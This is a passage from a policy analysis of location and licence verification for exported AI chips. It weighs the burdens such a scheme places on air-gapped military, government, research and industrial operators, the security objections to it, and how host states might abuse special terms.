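Foster has not published a text, and press accounts differ on when a chip would need a valid licence. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that a chip would need a valid licence to run at all. If the check happened only on connection, a cluster that never connected might never face it, and a smuggler could avoid it by staying offline. If every chip needed a licence to run, a lawful air-gapped cluster could operate with new chips if the law accepted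 licences delivered on a disk, but not if it required a live check with a government server.

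## Effects on legitimate operators

Many lawful operators keep AI chips offline for reasons unrelated to export control. How much a verification scheme burdens them depends on why they keep the chips offline and what the chips do when a check does not arrive.

### Sites that may not connect and sites that cannot

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the clearest examples of legitimate operators that use air-gapped systems. In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract to supply an air-gapped cloud to a NATO agency for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. Two months earlier, Google Cloud (2025) had announced a contract with the UK Ministry of Defence for a cloud built on the same air-gapped platform. According to Breaking Defense (2025), systems of this kind run on a government intranet.

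Governments can buy air-gapped clouds as a more or less standard product. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* describes a version that US intelligence agencies may use for Top Secret and Secret work, and that the Defense Department may use for Top Secret work. The Chip Security Act's requirements would not apply to such a cloud inside the United States, but they could apply to an ally's copy of it.

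These sites all have rules against connecting, but others would connect if they could. Kobuke, who works for Google's public-sector division, describes a rugged, transportable appliance that the US Air Force uses where links are blocked, intermittent or very slow. A mine or an offshore platform with an unreliable satellite link would be a comparable civilian site.

A site with a weak link can wait for the next connection, so a verification scheme may disrupt it very little if its chips' grace period is longer than its worst normal outage. Waiting does not help a site that is not allowed to connect. Some sites have both problems, such as the one using the Air Force appliance. The appliance is air-gapped and can handle work classified up to Secret, so a working satellite link nearby would not necessarily make an export check possible.

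Research laboratories and AI developers also have reasons to isolate clusters, though there is less public evidence for this. A laboratory may hold medical records or unpublished designs. An AI developer may want to protect its model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Someone could copy a one-terabyte model out of a building in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

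Nvidia notes that companies' AI systems increasingly hold proprietary models and sensitive data, and it explains how to maintain a fully air-gapped fleet of its small DGX Spark computers with a USB drive or a local server. This shows that there is demand for isolated AI hardware, but not that any leading developer air-gaps its main training clusters. A developer that sells access to a model has to connect at least the machines that serve customers.

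### What each kind of site would pay

A fail-open design still costs operators money, because the verifier expects evidence even though the chips can run without providing it. A fail-closed design adds the risk that the chips will stop running if the verifier doesn't receive that evidence.

| Site | Main cost if chips fail open | Added cost if chips fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Military or intelligence cluster | Disclosure of where the chips are, and visits by foreigners | Chips could stop during a conflict, when couriers cannot get through |
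| Air-gapped government cloud | Cleared staff to check every disk that leaves | One missed renewal could stop every agency that shares the cloud |
| Research laboratory | Staff time, often from a small team | Interrupted experiments and missed deadlines |
| Remote or industrial site | Little, if reports can wait for the link | A stop if an outage outlasts the grace period |
| AI developer protecting model weights | A security review of each outgoing disk | Lost computing, worth up to $480,000 a day at the example cluster |

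The last figure uses the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour.

A military site could miss a licence renewal for the same reason that it urgently needs its chips. A war, for example, may close the airport that the courier uses and also increase the cluster's workload. The average harm from a shutdown in ordinary years would understate this risk. Small units in the field could load long licences before they leave, but if a unit stayed out longer than planned, its computers would stop on a predictable date.

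Disclosure is a smaller problem for some sites than for others. The seller already has a record of how many chips it sold and who bought them, so the operator would newly reveal only which building the chips went to and whether they are still there. That may be harmless for a government data centre whose address is public. But if an intelligence agency bought the chips through a contractor, the same information could connect a secret building to the agency.

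A portable machine is even harder to fit into a location scheme because it has no single approved address. An inspector who finds it away from its base can conclude only that it is in use.

Inspections cost little if the operator can keep the rest of the cluster running. If an inspector opens 38 of the example cluster's 1,250 servers and keeps them off for 12 hours, the operator loses about $7,300 (38 × 8 × 12 × $2). If security rules require staff to clear all classified work from the hall for a day before a foreigner enters, the loss is $480,000. Visits every six weeks would then cost more than $4 million a year.

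Staff could avoid most of that by removing the storage drives from the sampled servers and taking the servers to an unclassified room in the same building. The inspector would see the chips but not the hall. If the inspector chose the servers on arrival and staff had to bring them within an hour, the servers could not have come from far away.

Fail-closed designs pose the most serious problems for services that must not stop. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and game consoles among the equipment that contains its chips. Many of these devices probably use chips too weak for these export rules to cover, but a hospital that runs diagnostic software on data-centre chips could still be at risk.

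### The labour of renewing by courier

The hours below are for carrying licences to the example cluster every 28 days and bringing signed replies back. They are assumptions, not measurements, and are based on a courier needing a full working week for each trip and staff being able to copy files to all 1,250 servers over the internal network.

| Task in each round | Hours |
|---|---|
| Issuer prepares and records the disk | 2 |
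| Courier travels, waits and returns | 40 |
| Two security officers check the disk on its way in and out | 8 |
| Two administrators load licences and collect replies | 8 |
| Staff deal with about 12 servers that fail to respond | 6 |
| Verifier checks the replies | 4 |
| **Total** | **68** |

Thirteen rounds a year take 884 hours, about half of one person's working year. At $100 an hour, plus $3,000 of travel per round, the annual cost is about $127,000. The cluster would earn about $175 million a year at the illustrative rental price, so renewal would cost less than 0.1 per cent of its income.

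The estimate depends on the site's rules. If staff had to plug a drive into each server by hand, at five minutes each, loading would take 104 hours a round instead of 8, and the annual total would rise to 2,132 hours. But the courier may be unnecessary, because licences and replies are signed and nobody can alter them undetected on the way. If the operator's own staff downloaded the licences at a connected office and carried them across the gap, the annual total would fall to 364 hours.

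Small sites would find a courier much harder to afford, because the journey takes as long for two servers as for 1,250. With a courier, a site with 16 chips might need 52 hours a round, which would cost about $107,000 a year including travel, while the chips would earn only about $280,000. Without the courier, the site would need 12 hours a round, at a cost of about $16,000. Requiring couriers would therefore be the greatest burden for small sites, even though diversion matters least there.

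Operators of fully isolated sites already have to carry in new drivers and security updates, so adding one more file to the same disk is little extra work. Carrying evidence out is a bigger change, especially at sites where guards have never let a disk leave.

Under a fail-closed design, a missed renewal costs far more than any of this labour. If licences reach the example cluster a week after the old ones expire, the operator loses 70,000 chip-days, worth $3.36 million, or 26 times the annual cost of the couriers. A sensible operator would therefore pay for a second courier and ask for spare licences long before worrying about staff hours. Under a fail-open design, the chips keep running, so a late courier leaves only a gap in the evidence.

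### Whether verification makes chips easier to attack

Operators of secret sites may object to a verification scheme even if it costs them nothing to run. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, opposed the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, arguing that security mechanisms create new weaknesses. Someone who found a flaw in one could learn where governments and armies keep their chips. An attacker could also use the mechanism to disable the chips, which could endanger lives if the systems that depend on them have no backup.

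The Center also warns that flaws would persist in older chips after the rules and the technology had changed. Security teams already struggle with products near the end of their life. The problem is likely to be severe at an air-gapped site, because staff have to bring in every fix by hand.

The Center and Nvidia both cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed it in 1993 to encrypt calls and data, with a built-in way for the government to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check has little in common with Clipper because it would be software under the owner's control, would not be secret, and could not read what the chip was processing.

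That reply is convincing for a signed location report, but less so for a licence that a chip needs in order to run. Like Clipper, a licensing scheme depends on outsiders holding keys safely, and it gives the holder of the signing key power over other people's machines. The Center's worry about disabled chips is therefore mainly an argument against fail-closed designs. The 2025 bill directed officials to study ways of modifying the functions of illegally acquired chips, but the June 2026 text does not direct anyone to require an off-switch.

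Read-only reports vary in how much they reveal. A minimal signed reply contains little beyond a chip's identity and firmware measurements. Fleet Intelligence also sends readings such as power use and workload levels, and Nvidia's *fleet intelligence agent* lists the containers (packaged programs) on each server among the things it monitors. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault data across all its customers to help predict failures.

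An adversary who saw those readings might be able to tell when an intelligence agency was unusually busy. The Action Fund accepts that power patterns could reveal AI training schedules, but argues that chip companies already collect such data, so a rough location adds little. That argument is reasonable for a commercial cloud that has already enrolled, but an intelligence agency with an air-gapped cluster has never sent anyone its power readings. Such a site should be asked only for the minimal reply.

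The agent is read-only when it works as intended, but it runs on every server and, like any software, could contain a flaw. Nvidia has published the agent's source code and lets customers save sample output to a file, so an operator can at least examine the code and see what data the agent would send out. An operator could also avoid permanently installed software by running the attestation tool once a month, when the challenges arrive.

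The Center also says that even an accurate location may be hard to interpret, because a server in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. An isolated site makes this worse, since the verifier cannot check its network traffic for clues about who is using it. Knowing the building is useful only with reliable records of who controls it.

### What a one-way gateway would change

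Some of these objections disappear if data can travel in only one direction, but which ones depends on the direction.

| Objection | Does it apply with an outward gateway? | Does it apply with an inward gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could send commands to the chips | No | Yes, if a harmful file passes as genuine |
| Reports could expose location or activity | Yes | No |
| An issuer could let the chips' licences expire | Yes, if they need licences | Yes, if they need licences |
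| Flaws could persist in older chips | Yes, though outsiders could not reach them through the gateway | Yes |
| Foreign buyers could distrust the scheme | Yes | Yes |

An outward gateway suits a fail-open design. The chips could report every day, and nobody could use the link to interfere with them. The challenges would still have to come in on a disk, which is a possible route for an attack. But one challenge for each of 1,250 servers is only 40 kilobytes in a fixed format, so staff could copy the numbers to a clean disk and discard everything else.

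The operator would have to let reports leave the site, and would probably want to limit their size. Most of the 200 megabytes in a monthly round of replies would be certificates that rarely change. If the verifier kept copies of the certificates and each chip sent only about a kilobyte of new data, the round would shrink to 10 megabytes and leave less room to hide other data.

A gateway that only lets data into the cluster suits licences that an issuer can sign in advance. It would remove the need for a courier and most of the risk that a renewal arrives late by accident. No secrets could leave through it, but the verifier would also receive no evidence from the cluster. The gateway would not protect the operator if the host state ordered the link cut.

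### Buyers who fear remote control

Fear of hidden controls can affect buyers whether or not the controls exist. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip it sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs as U.S. mulls* reports that Nvidia responded with a statement in English and Chinese, which denied that its chips contained any backdoor, kill switch or spyware and urged US policymakers not to require them.

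In its statement, Nvidia compares a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and it distinguishes this from optional software that the customer controls. That distinction may not reassure Beijing. TRT World's report on Nvidia's optional location software describes a backlash in China against geolocation tools, including the regulator's questions about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems.

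This episode is good evidence that a government can treat location features as a threat, but not that the threat is real. China has particular reasons to be suspicious, since it is the main target of the US controls and wants to build its own chip industry. A lawful buyer in a friendly country might react more mildly.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, argues that a partner country might restrict American hardware merely because it believes the US can see into its computers, even if no user data leaves. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* carries a similar argument from the Information Technology Industry Council, which accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify chip location but says a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled. Both groups represent sellers, and neither estimates how many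 sales would be lost.

Buyers could also draw conclusions from how the rules have changed. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service, then made it compulsory for non-US neoclouds within a year. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company yet knows which chip generations the requirement covers. Nvidia is also creating a team with government experience to assess the national security risks of its products and customers, which may reassure American officials without reassuring foreign defence ministries.

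A buyer who fears remote commands can easily protect itself by disconnecting the cluster. The chips keep working, and no outsider can send them anything. If many buyers did this, a rule meant to show where chips are would leave more of them out of contact, and a chip's failure to report would become weaker evidence of smuggling.

An operator who fears that the United States will refuse to renew its chip licences gains nothing from an air gap, because the licences expire offline too. It would have to stockpile licences, break the mechanism or buy different chips. Worried buyers are therefore more likely to go offline under fail-open reporting and more likely to switch suppliers under fail-closed licensing. How many would switch depends on whether the other supplier's chips are good enough.

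### Special terms and how a host state could abuse them

Several accommodations could make a scheme tolerable for lawful isolated sites, but each requires someone to decide that a site qualifies, and the evidence for that decision is often secret. A government hiding a diverted cluster would give the same reasons for refusing cameras, visits and reports as one protecting a real intelligence cluster.

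**Longer licences** save labour and reduce the risk of an accidental stop. A 365-day licence would cut the example cluster's courier rounds from 13 a year to one, and the work from 884 hours to 68. But a host state could describe a commercial cluster as a military one, obtain the long licences and take over the cluster the day after they arrived. It would then have a year of computing, about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, before the last chip stopped. 90-day licences would limit it to about 3.1 × 10^25 operations and require four or five courier rounds a year. They seem a better compromise for a cluster of this size, unless the site has a strong record and cannot manage with shorter licences.

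Trusted operators would face lighter checks because a reliable company vouches for the chips. This suits a government cloud that an American firm runs on the customer's premises, but according to Breaking Defense, a local partner often operates such clouds. A host state could request the same status for a company it owns, or order a trusted company's local staff to keep signing reports after the chips were gone. The status should therefore belong to a named company at a named site and lapse if control of either changes. Managers outside the host state could confirm the reports, but they would still depend on what the local staff told them.

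Local licence servers could keep some of the benefits of short licences without frequent deliveries. A server inside the site would hold permission for, say, 90 days and issue each chip a licence for one day at a time. If someone stole 40 chips from a cluster of 10,000, those 40 would stop working within a day and the rest would keep running. One server could serve several government buildings if an intranet links them.

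The local server protects well against the theft of a few chips but poorly against a host state that seizes the whole site, because the state would get the server too and could run everything until the 90 days ended. The state might also try to use the server's key to license smuggled chips. The issuer could prevent that by signing a fixed list of chip identities and a maximum allowance, which every chip would check before accepting a local licence.

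Inspectors whose security clearances the host state accepts, such as its own citizens or an ally's officials, could visit sites that would never admit an ordinary foreign auditor. They could report only whether the sampled chips were present, without describing the building. A host state could exploit this by choosing loyal inspectors, or by taking weeks to approve each visit while someone returned missing chips.

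The verifier could reduce both risks by agreeing on a pool of inspectors in advance and picking from it at random on the day. The pool would need people both governments trust, and small countries may have few candidates. IAPS's proposal for accredited private auditors could help fill the pool, though clearing them for secret sites would take extra time.

A host state could be allowed to place only a certain number of chips under special terms, with ordinary checks for the rest. This cap would limit the damage from all these forms of abuse without anyone having to judge whether a claim of secrecy was true. At the example cluster's speed, about 790 chips running for a year would complete 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A cap at that level would leave room for a good deal of classified analysis while keeping a year of hidden work at or below the threshold.

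Under the cap, a host state that lawfully wanted all 10,000 chips for secret work would have to choose between admitting cleared inspectors and buying fewer chips. Before the shipment left, the exporting government would have to decide how much it trusted that state, because it would have much less power to change the terms once the chips were behind the air gap.
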